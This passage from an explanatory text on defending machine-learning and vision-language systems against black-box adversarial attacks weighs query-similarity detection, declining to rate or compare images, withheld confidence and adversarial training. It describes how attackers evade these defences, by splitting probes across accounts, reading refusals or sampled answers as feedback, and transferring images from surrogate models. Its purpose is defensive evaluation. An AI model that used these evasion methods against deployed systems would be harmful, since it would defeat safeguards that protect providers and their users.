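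An attacker might also spread the probes over several accounts. The system can respond by comparing queries from all its users, but that increases the risk of false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found no matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. This is encouraging, but benchmarks don't reproduce everything customers do. A customer might upload five photographs from the same burst, or crop a picture and try again after a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues object that there is no evidence that ordinary users avoid sending similar queries.

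Because these detectors examine inputs, they work the same way whether the system returns a verdict, a label or a caption. Written inputs are harder to compare because similarity can be defined in several ways. The earlier review, "The plot is dull and the acting is quite poor", contains eight three-word runs. The altered version, "The storyline is drab and the acting is quite meagre", shares three of them. A fingerprint based on word runs could detect that overlap, but "A tedious story with weak performances" shares none of the runs.

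An embedding could match all three reviews by meaning. This can expose text attacks because their queries have to preserve the meaning of the original and so resemble each other. But honest messages can also be similar, as when thousands of customers ask a delivery company where their parcel is. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 customers and there are ten attackers, it raises 100 false alarms and catches at most ten attackers. Comparing only messages from the same account would reduce the false alarms but make it easier to evade detection by splitting an attack across accounts.

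### Declining to rate or compare

An attacker can get feedback from a language model by asking how confident it is or asking it to choose between two images, so a provider could train the model to decline both requests. This would block the comparison stage of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but that stage added little on some models, and the transferred images would still work.

Attackers could also still ask the model yes-or-no questions about a photograph and, if the model samples its answers, repeat a question to estimate the share of "yes" replies. Refusals can give attackers feedback too, as the withheld captions did in the earlier example, if the model declines more often as it becomes less certain.

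Many legitimate tasks require comparing images. Users ask which of two photographs is sharper, whether a crack in a wall has grown, or how a corrected page differs from the first proof. A provider could refuse to compare images only when they are almost identical, as they are in the attack. The system would not need to remember earlier queries, because both images arrive in the same one. But this would also block users comparing photographs of the crack or versions of the page, since those images are nearly identical too.

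Losing stated confidence may matter less. In tests by Plaud and colleagues, asking a model for a numerical confidence gave a much worse estimate of its calibration error than asking one threshold question per input. A company could therefore remove stated confidence and offer threshold queries for checking calibration, but those queries would also give attackers a more accurate score. The company could reduce this risk by allowing only one threshold query per input, though it would then have to recognise slightly altered copies of earlier inputs.

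A fixed prompt, like the shop's, has the same effect as a refusal and costs nothing if customers only need a product description.

### Robust models and slower attacks

One way to tell whether a defence makes a system more robust is to submit a finished adversarial image once, without any search. The table shows how the defended systems would respond.

| Defence | Reply to a finished adversarial image |
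|---|---|
| Withheld scores | The same wrong label |
| "Unknown" at low confidence | "Unknown" if confidence is low, otherwise the same wrong label |
| PredCoin | If flagged, the runner-up label half the time, which may be correct |
| Gradient confusion | The same wrong label with different probabilities |
| Detection of similar queries | The same wrong label, unless the image matches one in memory |

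Adversarial training changes the model itself by teaching it to classify altered images correctly. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a white-box attack from 2.3% to 51.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.1% to 82.6%. Guo and colleagues found that two such methods lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7.75 and 9.37 points, compared with 1.16 for PredCoin. Adding PredCoin to the second method improved protection further but lowered this accuracy by another 3.93 points.

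Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers undervalue defences that only slow an attacker down. A login page that locks an account after several failures limits the number of guesses and gives the owner time to respond, even though the password is no harder to guess. The same reasoning supports query detection for an online service. It doesn't apply when attackers can run a copy of the model on their own hardware, because they can then search without triggering an alert.

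A defence that distorts feedback can make a model seem more robust than it is. In the gradient-confusion tests, Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%, although the classifier gave every image the same label as before. A tester should therefore also run a label-only attack and submit adversarial images prepared on a surrogate model. A tester with access to the model can also switch off the defence and measure the smallest change to an image that causes an error.
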